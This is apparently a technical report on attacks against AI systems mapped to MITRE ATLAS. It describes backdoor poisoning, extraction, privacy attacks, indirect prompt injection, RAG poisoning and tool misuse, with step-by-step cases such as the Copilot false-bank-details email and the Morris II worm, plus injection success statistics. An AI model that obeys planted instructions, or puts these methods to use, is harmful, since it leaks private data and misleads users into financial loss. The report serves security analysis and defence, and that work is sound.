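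The researchers chose gibberish output, a fairly harmless backdoor, because they could measure it during training. They also tested a more dangerous backdoor in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect.

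Even the largest of these models is small by current standards. Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). That is about 90 times as much text as the largest model in the poisoning experiments had, and it is uncertain whether 250 documents would still be enough. For a team with a smaller model of its own, the practical lesson is to find out who can write to each source of training data. If the bank fine-tunes its assistant on past customer conversations, any customer can contribute a few examples.

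### Model extraction and privacy attacks

In model extraction, an attacker trains an imitation on a model's answers, using only the query interface and a large, varied set of inputs. Attackers can recover some simple models exactly. For example, a credit-scoring model that multiplies 20 details about a customer by 20 weights and adds a constant has 21 unknown numbers. If the interface returns the exact score, 21 well-chosen queries produce 21 equations, enough to solve for all the unknowns. A large neural network has far too many parameters for this, so the attacker usually trains an imitation that gives similar answers on the inputs that matter. Returning only "approved" or "declined" instead of a score makes each query less informative. Limiting queries and checking for accounts that send unusual numbers of them also make extraction harder. Once the attacker has a copy, the victim cannot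 take it back, and the attacker can use it as the proxy for an evasion attack.

Privacy attacks use the same access to learn about the training data. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model trained on it. If the training data came from patients at an HIV clinic, confirming that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they were trained on, so in the simplest method the attacker submits the record and guesses that it was in the training data if the loss is below some threshold. A more careful attacker trains comparison models with and without the record to learn what loss to expect in each case.

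Membership inference works best on models that have memorised their training data, and false alarms can make it useless. For example, a test might flag 60% of the records that were in the training data and 40% of those that were not. An attacker who tries it on 10,000 records, of which 100 were in the data, would get 60 correct flags and 3,960 false ones. A team judging this risk should ask how many records an attack can identify with almost no false alarms, because average accuracy doesn't show this.

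In model inversion, the attacker works backwards from a model's output to an input. With a face-recognition model, the attacker picks a name, starts with a meaningless image and keeps changing it to raise the model's score for that name. The optimisation is much the same as in evasion, except that the image doesn't have to stay close to an original. If the model learned the name from photographs of one person, the result may resemble that person, but for a broad category such as "dog", it will not correspond to any particular photograph. The attacker needs detailed scores or, better, the model's weights.

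Kiribuchi and colleagues match membership inference (.000), inversion (.001) and extraction (.002) to sub-techniques of AML.T0024, which covers taking information out through a model's interface. They put leaks of training data from language models under a separate technique, LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057). They found no ATLAS entry for attribute inference, which deduces a missing detail in someone's record, or for property inference, which uncovers a general fact about the training data. A team with sensitive training data should still consider both attacks.

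### Prompt injection

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any fetched documents as one sequence of tokens. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give some parts more authority than others. Prompt injection is possible because this design does not guarantee that the model will treat a document purely as information.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text. This needs no special access, and the attacker usually wants to get round the developer's rules or reveal hidden instructions. The damage is often limited to what that user could already reach, unless the application has given the model wider access.

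In the indirect form (AML.T0051.001), the attacker only has to put text where the model will read it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text that tells an agent to forward a month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the email and, if the attack succeeds, sends the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without knowing anything about them. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act for the user. Browser agents are especially hard to protect because, as Anthropic notes in its work on defences, any web page, advertisement or embedded document may carry instructions.

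### How often prompt injection succeeds

Success rates published in 2026 run from 0% to more than 95%. Much of the difference comes from how hard the attacker tries.

The easiest test to run uses one fixed message. Reflection AI tested eleven models on two sets of tasks by hiding the same message, written as if it came from the user, in the results that agents received from their tools. On the second set, the attack succeeded in none of the 560 attempts against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and in 45.4% of those against Inkling 1T. When Reflection AI added a short policy to the agent's instructions, telling it to treat tool results as data and ignore any instructions in them, the rate fell to 4.6% for Inkling 1T and from 38.6% to 11.6% for GPT-OSS-120B. A low rate can also mean that an agent does very little. Nemotron 3 Ultra followed the message in 4.6% of attempts without the policy, but it completed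 only 21.7% of the same set of tasks when nobody was attacking it.

Attackers succeed far more often when they revise their text. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports tests of seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks. Fixed injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of the tasks. When the researchers allowed up to 64 attempts per task and adapted the text to the agent's responses, the rate rose to 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5, and between 78.81% and 95.41% for the other five. The results for Beam were similar. It followed Reflection AI's fixed message in fewer than 4% of attempts. When the security company Gray Swan let an automated attacker make up to 200 attempts per scenario, single attempts rarely worked, but at least one injection succeeded in most scenarios.

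*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that every model tested became significantly less resistant as attackers became more capable. A measured rate can therefore come to understate the risk even if the model never changes.

Success rates also depend on whether they count attempts or scenarios. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who tries 200 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much harder than others. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate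 would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt.

In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. But *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were more vulnerable as coding agents than as browser agents. None of 140 hand-written attacks succeeded against the browser agents, a result compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.6%. Against the coding agents, hand-written attacks hidden in skills, which are add-on packages of instructions, succeeded up to 100% of the time. Because results can vary this much between settings, teams need figures for a setting close to their own.

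*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models from late 2025. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers would often lack this information, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. However, most scenarios also required the agent's final answer to conceal the attack, so the rates leave out attacks that did the damage but left a visible clue.

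Developers' own figures have improved quickly. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder reported no successful attacks on its successor, Opus 5, in 129 browser scenarios. By Saban's method, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.8%. On Gray Swan's more general benchmark, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September 2026, Anthropic described Fable 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

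Indirect prompt injection succeeded more often than direct injection in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks from OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded, compared with an average of 3.77% in its indirect tests. These figures are shares of attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product. The developers also used different attackers and tasks, so their percentages do not provide a ranking.

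### RAG poisoning

In RAG poisoning (AML.T0070), the attacker plants a document in the collection that a model searches. The attacker may need an account on the company wiki, or just an email address if the system indexes incoming mail, as in the Microsoft 365 Copilot and Morris II cases.

A typical RAG system converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together. It also converts the user's question into an embedding and fetches the few passages closest to it. A poisoned passage must be among those few and must then affect the answer. To improve its ranking, the attacker writes about the right subject in words that users are likely to choose. If a bank's system already has a dozen good passages about lost cards, a new one may never reach the model. An obscure question that no existing document answers is an easier target.

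The attack's probability of success is the probability that the system fetches the passage multiplied by the probability that the passage works once the model reads it. Most injection tests give the agent the text directly, so they measure only the second probability. If the bank's system fetched a poisoned passage for 10% of relevant questions, and the assistant followed it 4% of the time, the attack would succeed on 0.4% of those questions. On a busy service, that could still affect many customers.

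The passage doesn't need to contain an instruction. It could give a false telephone number for the bank's fraud department, and an assistant that resisted every injected instruction would still repeat it. Unlike training data poisoning, the attack can start as soon as the system indexes the document. It ends when somebody removes the document and any stored copies, but by then people who called the number may have lost money.

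### Misuse of an agent's tools

The ATLAS technique for this is AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), and the attacker usually needs a successful injection first. The agent reads the planted text, chooses a tool, fills in the details and makes the call with its own permissions. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) compares this to remote code execution, in which an intruder runs programs on someone else's computer. The attacker takes control of powerful tools without exploiting any fault in their code, so patching the tools will not help. When the bank's assistant asks to block a card, the card system can check whether the assistant has permission, but not whether the request came from the customer or from a planted document.

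The agent's permissions limit what the attacker can do. If the assistant can block only the cards of the customer who is logged in, a successful injection cannot affect anyone else's. Requiring a person to approve each action also helps, but only if that person can see what the action involves. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an approval screen that shows "Update customer record" when the action is a direct change to a production database. Checking the agent's final answer is also unreliable. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, thousands of attacks succeeded and left no sign in the agent's answer to the user.

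*BrowseSafe++* reports separate results for attacks meant to alter an agent's answer and attacks meant to change something in the application. When attackers adapted their attempts, 40.57% of the attacks on Sonnet 5's answers succeeded, but only 7.90% of those that required a change in the application did. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81.43% and 28.52%. The other five agents were much weaker, with between 59.45% and 91.41% of attempted changes succeeding. An overall success rate can therefore obscure a large difference in possible harm, especially for the more resistant agents.

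### Malicious model files and packages

An attacker can also reach a system through a file its developers download. The attacker needs no access to the victim's network, but someone in the victim's organization has to choose the file and open it.

Some file formats for storing a model's weights can also hold code. Files in Python's pickle format, which many developers have used to store models, can include commands that run when a program loads the file. An attacker can publish such a file under a convincing name, perhaps as an improved version of a popular model. When a developer loads it, the hidden code runs with the developer's permissions, before the model is even used. The attacker can then steal passwords or install other software, as in an ordinary intrusion. Malicious code packages work in much the same way, often under a name that differs from a well-known one by a letter or two.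 The skills in Saban's coding tests show that agents have a similar weakness, except that the harmful content can be plain language.

Publishing the file falls under Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (AML.T0115). Kiribuchi and colleagues match the victim's opening of the file to AML.T0011.000, a form of User Execution.

Formats that store only numbers prevent the hidden-code attack, and opening unfamiliar files in an isolated environment limits the damage. Neither measure detects a backdoor in the weights. A matching hash confirms only that the file is the one its publisher released, and the publisher may be the attacker.

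### Access, cost and persistence

The costs in the table are rough judgements, since few studies estimate what an attack costs. Attackers can combine attacks from different rows. For example, a poisoned document may deliver the prompt injection that makes a model misuse a tool, so a cheap attack that has little effect alone can enable a damaging one.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Main cost | How long it lasts |
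|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A way to submit inputs; weights or a good proxy help | Computing time or many queries | Until the model or its input checks change |
| Training data poisoning | A way to add or change training examples | Low for some web data; the attacker must wait for training | Potentially the life of the model, though clean training may weaken it |
| Model extraction | Query interface | Many queries, then training the copy | Permanent, because the victim cannot recall the copy |
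| Membership inference | Query interface and the record in question | Few queries per record; comparison models cost more | Permanent, once the attacker has learned the answer |
| Model inversion | Detailed scores or the weights | Computing time or many queries | Permanent, once the attacker has the information |
| Direct prompt injection | An ordinary user's access | Time spent finding text that works | Usually one conversation |
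| Indirect prompt injection | A way to place text that the model will read | Very low for a fixed message, higher for adapted ones | As long as the model keeps reading the text |
| RAG poisoning | A way to add or edit indexed documents | Writing a passage that ranks highly | Until someone removes the document and stored copies |
| Misuse of an agent's tools | Influence over the agent, usually by injection | Little beyond the injection | The action may be irreversible, such as a payment |
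| Malicious model file or package | A victim who downloads and opens it | Making the file and getting people to trust it | Until the victim removes everything it installed and replaces stolen passwords |

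## Turning an incident into a mapped case study

Reports of attacks on AI systems come as blog posts, conference talks and server logs, and few include catalogue identifiers. To turn one into a case study, an analyst works out what the attacker did, in what order and why, then finds the catalogue entry that fits each action.

1. Collect the evidence, including the first-hand report, any logs or messages behind it and the vendor's response.
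2. Mark each claim as observed, inferred or only possible.
3. Cut the account into steps, starting a new one whenever the attacker's action or purpose changes.
4. For each step, choose the tactic, then a technique under it, then a sub-technique if the evidence is specific enough.
5. Number the steps and link each one to whatever follows from it.
6. Mark the case as an incident or an exercise, and record the date, the attacker, the target and, for an incident, who reported it.
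7. Ask a second analyst to map the same evidence without seeing the first mapping, then settle the differences.

In *Best Practices for MITRE ATT&CK Mapping* (2023), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends choosing the tactic before the technique. This advice also suits ATLAS. A tactic is what the attacker wanted at a given point in the incident. ATLAS has only 16 tactics, and choosing one leaves the analyst with a much shorter list of techniques to compare.

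### Evidence and inference

Public databases are good for finding cases but usually lack the detail needed to map them. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 1,366 distinct incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. Nearly every entry has a title, a date and a short summary. Contributors often leave out the optional details, such as the attacker's intent or how the system failed, so the analyst has to ask whoever investigated the attack.

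First-hand evidence is harder to interpret. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 practitioners who turn raw attack data into reports for other organisations. Thirteen had trouble separating traces of the attack from ordinary activity, and ten had trouble mapping behaviour to a standard catalogue. Most of the work was manual, and only three of the 18 used language models for it.

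Suppose the bank's logs show that its assistant fetched a document and then blocked a card belonging to another customer. The analyst has observed the fetch and the block, but has only inferred that text in the document caused the block. The analyst can test that inference by running a copy of the assistant with and without the document. The possibility that the same text could have blocked ten thousand cards belongs in a discussion of the risk, not in the list of the attacker's actions.

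### The Copilot case, step by step

In August 2024, researchers at Zenity showed how an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's emails and documents, give out false bank details. The outsider only had to send an email. MITRE records the attack as AML.CS0026, with 14 steps numbered S00 to S13.

| Step | Tactic | Technique | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| S00 | Reconnaissance | Gather RAG-Indexed Targets (AML.T0064) | The researchers found that Copilot indexes every email an inbox receives, even if nobody opens it |
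| S01 | AI Model Access | AI-Enabled Product or Service (AML.T0047) | They used Copilot while developing the attack and carrying it out |
| S02 | Discovery | Discover LLM System Information: Special Character Sets (AML.T0069.000) | They probed Copilot to find the markers that separate parts of its prompt |
| S03 | Discovery | Discover LLM System Information: System Instruction Keywords (AML.T0069.001) | They found the names that Copilot uses for its search function and for emails |
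| S04 | Resource Development | Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066) | They wrote a passage answering a likely question about a company's bank details, with the attacker's account in it |
| S05 | Resource Development | LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065) | By trial and error on a separate copy of Copilot, they wrote instructions that overrode its own |
| S06 | Initial Access | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) | They emailed the text to a user at the target organisation |
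| S07 | Defense Evasion | LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068) | They disguised the malicious part so that the recipient would not notice it |
| S08 | Persistence | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | Copilot stored the email, so the text could take effect whenever a search fetched it |
| S09 | Defense Evasion | False RAG Entry Injection (AML.T0071) | An imitation marker made the passage look like an extract from a real document |
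| S10 | Execution | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | When the user asked for the bank details, Copilot read the planted instructions and followed them |
| S11 | Privilege Escalation | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | The instructions made Copilot rely on this email alone and ignore its other search results |
| S12 | Defense Evasion | LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation: Citations (AML.T0067.000) | Copilot cited the email in its usual style, which made the answer look trustworthy |
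| S13 | Impact | External Harms: Financial Harm (AML.T0048.000) | A user who believed the answer would send money to the wrong account |

Anyone who looks up the case in the data file has to sort the steps by number, because MITRE lists them there by technique.

The target organisation could have seen very little before S06. The earlier steps are preparation, and the researchers did much of that work on their own copy of Copilot. The first six steps are useful for understanding the attack, but a defender who wants to detect it has to start with the email.

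S09 to S12 all happened while Copilot was producing one answer. They are separate steps because different phrases in the email had different purposes, and a defence against one phrase might not stop the others. *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (Bargury, 2024), the Zenity talk on attacks of this kind, uses only three parts: a way in, a jailbreak (text that overrides the model's rules) and a way to cause harm. The number of steps in a case study is therefore a poor measure of how sophisticated the attack was.

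MITRE gives the tactic at step S11 as Privilege Escalation, but Copilot already had permission to search the user's email and gained no new access. Execution, another tactic under which ATLAS lists this technique, arguably fits better. Step S13 did not happen, because this was an exercise and nobody made the transfer. MITRE words it as what would follow if the victim did.

The labels fit the attack unusually closely. According to Zenity Labs, MITRE added the case as a result of their collaboration, which also added new techniques to the catalogue. An analyst mapping an unfamiliar attack will probably find it harder to choose labels.

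### ShadowRay and steps that "could" have happened

Most of the ShadowRay incident (AML.CS0023) would look familiar to someone who had never worked with AI. Ray is an open-source framework for running AI workloads on clusters of machines. Its job interface has no login and runs any code it receives, and the default settings may expose it to the internet. Researchers at the security company Oligo found that attackers had been exploiting exposed clusters for at least seven months.

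| Step | Tactic | Technique | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| S00 | Reconnaissance | Active Scanning (AML.T0006) | No finding given |
| S01 | Initial Access | Exploit Public-Facing Application (AML.T0049) | Months of active exploitation, according to the case summary |
| S02 | Collection | AI Artifact Collection (AML.T0035) | Several organisations' production workloads running on exposed clusters |
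| S03 | Credential Access | Unsecured Credentials (AML.T0055) | Passwords, keys and access tokens, including tokens for OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| S04 | Exfiltration | Exfiltration via Cyber Means (AML.T0025) | Signs of reverse shells, connections that let an intruder run commands from elsewhere |
| S05 | Initial Access | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model (AML.T0010.003) | No finding given |
| S06 | Impact | External Harms: Financial Harm (AML.T0048.000) | Signs of cryptocurrency miners |

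Only S02 and S05 specifically involve AI models or data. The rest of the path is scanning, an exposed service, stolen keys and computing at someone else's expense. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, says that the lack of a login is a design decision and that users should run Ray only on a safe network. An analyst can still label S01 Exploit Public-Facing Application, but should note that the attackers used the interface as designed, because a team that only looks for unpatched faults would miss the problem.

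MITRE describes all seven steps as things that attackers "can" or "could" do. For four of them, it adds findings from Oligo's researchers, which vary in strength. The miners are good evidence that somebody was using the victims' machines at their expense. Finding access tokens on a cluster, however, shows only that an intruder could have taken them. A reverse shell would let someone copy files out, but it doesn't prove that anyone did. For S05, in which attackers use stolen tokens to replace a company's models with malicious ones, the entry contains no evidence that anyone tried.

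Case studies of exercises can also mix steps that were carried out with hypothetical ones. In the ATLAS case based on the work of Carlini and colleagues, the researchers bought expired domains and tracked requests to them. The case also includes creating poisoned images and putting them at those addresses, which an adversary could have done next.

ATLAS has no field that shows whether a step in an incident was observed, inferred or only possible, so the wording is the only clue. A team that counted every step of every incident as real-world use would exaggerate what attackers have done. In its own records, a team can add a column for this distinction and leave the possible steps out of any count.

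The links between steps can also mislead. Each step has a "leads-to" field, which in all three cases discussed here lists only the next step in the sequence. The ShadowRay record therefore shows the replacement of a victim's models leading to financial harm, although cryptocurrency mining doesn't require any model. A reader who took the links for dependencies would wrongly conclude that protecting the models stops the mining. The field can hold more than one step, so a record can branch where the attack did.

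### Morris II and disputed labels

Morris II (AML.CS0024) is a worm that three researchers built in 2024 to spread between email assistants. The target was an assistant that stores incoming emails and fetches old ones when drafting replies. The researchers' email contained text that made the assistant copy that text into its reply, along with private data from the mailbox. Much of this resembles the Copilot attack. MITRE added both cases on the same day in March 2025 but labelled them differently.

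| Action | Copilot case | Morris II |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the text before the attack | LLM Prompt Crafting (Resource Development) | LLM Prompt Injection: Direct (Execution) |
| Sending an email that the system stores | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (Initial Access) and RAG Poisoning (Persistence) | AI Agent Tool Invocation (Execution) |
| The assistant fetches the email and obeys it | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (Execution) | LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered (Execution) |

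Both labels in the last row are defensible. The injection was indirect because it arrived in an email, and triggered because a later event set it off. The row above it is harder to justify. MITRE's description of the Morris II step ends with the email compromising the RAG system, which is what RAG Poisoning means. A search of ATLAS for RAG Poisoning cases will not find Morris II, and the case study also has no Initial Access step for readers studying how attackers get in.

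The tactic assigned to the worm's defining feature is also debatable. MITRE puts LLM Prompt Self-Replication under Persistence, but a worm that spreads from one person's assistant to another's is surely also moving laterally. ATLAS had no Lateral Movement tactic of its own when MITRE added the case, which may fully explain the choice.

### Incident or exercise

Whether a case is an incident or an exercise depends on who carried out the attack and why, not on whether it caused harm. In July 2025, someone inserted instructions into Amazon Q, a coding assistant, telling it to delete users' files, and Amazon released the altered version. A syntax error stopped the code from running, but MITRE still records the case as an incident. It does the same for Skynet, unfinished malware with an embedded prompt injection that failed against every model the investigators tried.

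By contrast, MITRE records an exercise in which researchers found that ChatGPT recommended a software package that did not exist. They published an empty package under the invented name and counted more than 30,000 downloads. This exercise reached far more people than either of those incidents seems to have. Analysts can judge how serious a case was better from its steps than from the label "incident".

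### How far human analysts agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between analysts with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts each find a technique in 10 of 100 sentences, and seven of those sentences are the same. They agree on 94 of the 100 sentences, but they would agree on about 82 by chance, since most sentences don't contain the technique. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only 0.67.

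Published results for ATT&CK are close to this. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026) had two people label 2,076 sentences from 83 incident reports, ignoring sub-techniques. After the annotators revisited 981 sentences with poor agreement, the average kappa was 0.68. Kappa did not pass the researchers' threshold of 0.7 for 49 of the 114 techniques used. Many of those techniques appeared only a few times, so their individual scores are unreliable.

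Agreement was somewhat better, at 0.76, when Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *CTI2TTP* which techniques appeared in each of 150 complete reports. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers judged whether labels already assigned to 25 reports were right, which ought to be an easier task. Their kappa was 0.67, using a version of the measure that penalises near misses less. The three figures aren't strictly comparable, but none is evidence that a single analyst's mapping is safe to use unchecked.

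Much of the existing data still reflects only one person's reading of each report. A single expert labelled all of *AnnoCTR* (2024), a dataset of threat reports, and a second annotator checked agreement on nine documents. Labels also pass from reports into ATT&CK. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) gives the example of a report on the hacking group Lyceum that ends with a table of eight techniques. ATT&CK lists exactly the same eight, probably because the contributor copied them. If a team finds the same mapping in a report and in ATT&CK, both may reflect a single opinion.

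### How accurate language models are

Studies of automated mapping use three measures. Precision is the share of a model's labels that are correct. Recall is the share of the correct labels that the model finds. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is low if either is low.

In *Beyond Single Reports*, Haque, Hamer and colleagues (2026) compared 29 automated methods, many trained on *AnnoCTR*, on reports about three well-known attack campaigns. The table shows their results alongside those of Ryan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues.

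| Study | Material | Method | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | Single sentences from 83 reports | Seven open models, up to 236 billion parameters | 0.22, or 0.32 when a model could look up ATT&CK's definitions |
| Cheng and colleagues | 150 complete reports | GPT-4o, asked to reason step by step | 0.58 |
| Cheng and colleagues | The same 150 reports | GPT-4o in a four-stage pipeline | 0.87 |
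| Haque and colleagues | 90 reports, pooled by campaign | 29 methods, including the small model Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 for SolarWinds, 0.55 for XZ Utils |

The scores depend heavily on the input text. The GPT-4o prompt that scored 0.58 on complete reports scored only 0.13 on a corrected version of TRAM, an older set of labelled sentences. A model given a complete report has several chances to find each technique, but it has to guess at the context when given a single sentence. Combining reports helps for the same reason. When Haque and colleagues combined each language model's answers across all the reports on a campaign, the median F1 was 0.60, compared with 0.48 in earlier tests on single reports.

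The method also matters, perhaps more than the choice of model. Cheng and colleagues' pipeline first splits a report into single actions and finds the sentences that describe each one. It then proposes several techniques for each action, checks them against those sentences and MITRE's definitions, and discards any without strong support. For techniques that appeared in fewer than five reports, F1 rose from 0.31 to 0.73. The researchers built both the pipeline and the benchmark, so an independent test might show weaker results. Still, a human analyst can use the same procedure, comparing the passage with the definition for each label.

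Vasan and colleagues tested more recent models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2) on raw evidence, including records of malware run in a sandbox (an isolated test environment). The models found techniques that fixed rules had missed, but they struggled to support every claim with evidence. The researchers concluded that an expert must review every step.

Finer labels, such as sub-techniques, are even harder to assign correctly. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) reports a test on sequences of computer commands, in which the best language model's top five guesses included the right sub-technique only 44% of the time. Some sequences were compatible with several related techniques, so no model could determine the intended one from the commands alone.

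Mapping errors carry over into the choice of defences. Haque and colleagues compared the defensive measures each campaign required with those a team would choose from the automated mappings. Even the best method for each campaign missed eight of the 32 to 38 measures required.

There is hardly any comparable evidence for ATLAS. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o agents to extract tactics and techniques from more than 300 papers and compared the results with 26 ATLAS cases. The purpose was to find threats that ATLAS lacked, not to measure how often a model picks the right label. Models are probably less accurate on ATLAS than on ATT&CK, because they have far fewer mapped examples to learn from and the entries change every month.

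### Common mapping errors

The first three rows of the table are mistakes that CISA's guidance warns against: jumping to a conclusion, missing a technique that the account implies, and confusing one technique with another. The other rows come from the cases and studies above and from *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026), in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned threat reports into adversary emulation plans. About 74% of the techniques in its plans were in the original reports, and the plans included only 52% of the techniques in the reports.

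| Error | How it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jumping to a conclusion | No passage or log entry supports the label | ShadowRay's S05, if a team counts it as something attackers did |
| Missing an implied technique | The path has a gap, such as harm with no way in | Morris II has no Initial Access step |
| Confusing similar techniques | Two analysts choose different entries with nearly the same description | Haque and colleagues found methods confusing Develop Capabilities (making tools) with Obtain Capabilities (getting them from others) |
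| Matching a keyword | The report and the technique's name share a word, but the definition doesn't fit | In the tests by Ryan and colleagues, a model read that an attacker "staged" ransomware and chose Data Staged, which is about gathering data to steal |
| Choosing the wrong tactic | The tactic is not what the attacker gained from the step | Arguably S11 of the Copilot case |
| Being too specific | Nothing in the evidence rules out the neighbouring sub-techniques | A report mentions a phishing email, and the analyst assumes it had an attachment |
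| Using an invalid identifier | The identifier is not in the release that the mapping cites | About 5% of the actions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's plans |
| Copying a mapping | The labels match a published table exactly, and nobody can point to the passages behind them | Probably ATT&CK's entry for the Lyceum report |

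## How new techniques enter the catalogue

A mapped attack gets into ATLAS only if someone tells MITRE about it and MITRE accepts it. This can take years. In December 2022, a commercial phishing detector logged web pages with company logos that someone had altered by hand. The altered logos fooled the part of the detector that compares a page with well-known brands, but other parts still flagged the pages. Norton's research group reported the attack, and it became case study AML.CS0032 in September 2025. This is almost certainly the case study that MITRE credits to a user submission in its release notes, since no other in the data file dates from that month.

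### Submission and review

Anyone can propose a technique, a mitigation or a case study through the ATLAS website. MITRE then decides whether the behaviour is new. Its written rules are clearest for ATT&CK, where it asks contributors to search the existing entries first, list the ones they checked and explain how their example differs. MITRE uses many contributions to strengthen existing entries.

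ATLAS reviewers seem to work in much the same way, judging by what they have published. In 2024 the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton gathered research on membership inference, which ATLAS used to further illustrate an existing technique. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) also lists techniques that MITRE added because of new case studies. Two of them, Discover LLM Hallucinations and Publish Hallucinated Entities, fit the case in which researchers published a package under a name that ChatGPT had invented. Looking for names that a model makes up was a new kind of preparation. ATLAS added the purchase of internet domains for an attack, which was not new, as a form of a broader technique, Acquire Infrastructure.

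If the bank submitted the attack on its assistant, MITRE would probably add a case study but no new technique, because the catalogue already covers the planted document, the injected instruction and the misuse of the card-blocking tool. The bank would have a stronger argument for a new technique if the attacker had done something that required a different defence.

These decisions are not final. Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool, new in February 2026, was a sub-technique by July.

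The maturity labels set a minimum standard of evidence, since even a Feasible technique must have worked in a research or academic setting. The evidence for case studies varies more. Five of the 68 in the July 2026 file have no references, including two of Microsoft's own exercises and one by MITRE's red team, so readers have to rely on the organisation's own account of what happened.

### Secure AI and AI Incident Sharing

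Much of the new material comes through MITRE's Secure AI project. Cunningham and Dotter list 16 participants in the phase that ended in April 2026. Five are banks (Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered), and others include Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Siemens and Verizon. Ten of the 16 had also taken part in 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are on neither list, although researchers often attack their products in the case studies.

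Members' early proposals drew heavily on public research. Verizon pointed to a user of the social network X who posts ways to get around models' rules. Standard Chartered warned that attackers who have a model's weights could remove its safety training. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, brought its own demonstration of ransomware hidden in an image-recognition model. These additions were useful, but none described an attack on a member's own systems.

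The AI Incident Sharing initiative is meant to collect reports of attacks that companies would rather not publicise. According to MITRE (2024), anyone can submit an attack or accident through a public website, and MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership. Members receive anonymised data on incidents at other organisations. MITRE compares the scheme to one it runs for aviation, in which participants share safety data to find hazards before they cause accidents.

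A bank might well report an attack to this group that it would never describe in public. But outsiders cannot check or count these reports, and it is unclear how much of the information reaches ATLAS. Seventeen of the 18 public incidents are listed with the name of the organisation that reported them, and the other with the names of the researchers involved.

### Zenity's agent techniques

In September 2025, MITRE added 14 entries to ATLAS, seven techniques and seven sub-techniques. MITRE and Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, adapted them from Zenity's open-source catalogue, the AI Agents Attack Matrix.

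Several of the new techniques describe what an attacker can do after gaining some influence over an agent. The attacker can find out which tools and data sources the agent has (Discover AI Agent Configuration), look for passwords in the documents it searches (RAG Credential Harvesting) and send the results out through one of its tools (Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation). Other techniques make the effect last, for example by changing the agent's memory or editing a configuration file that several agents share.

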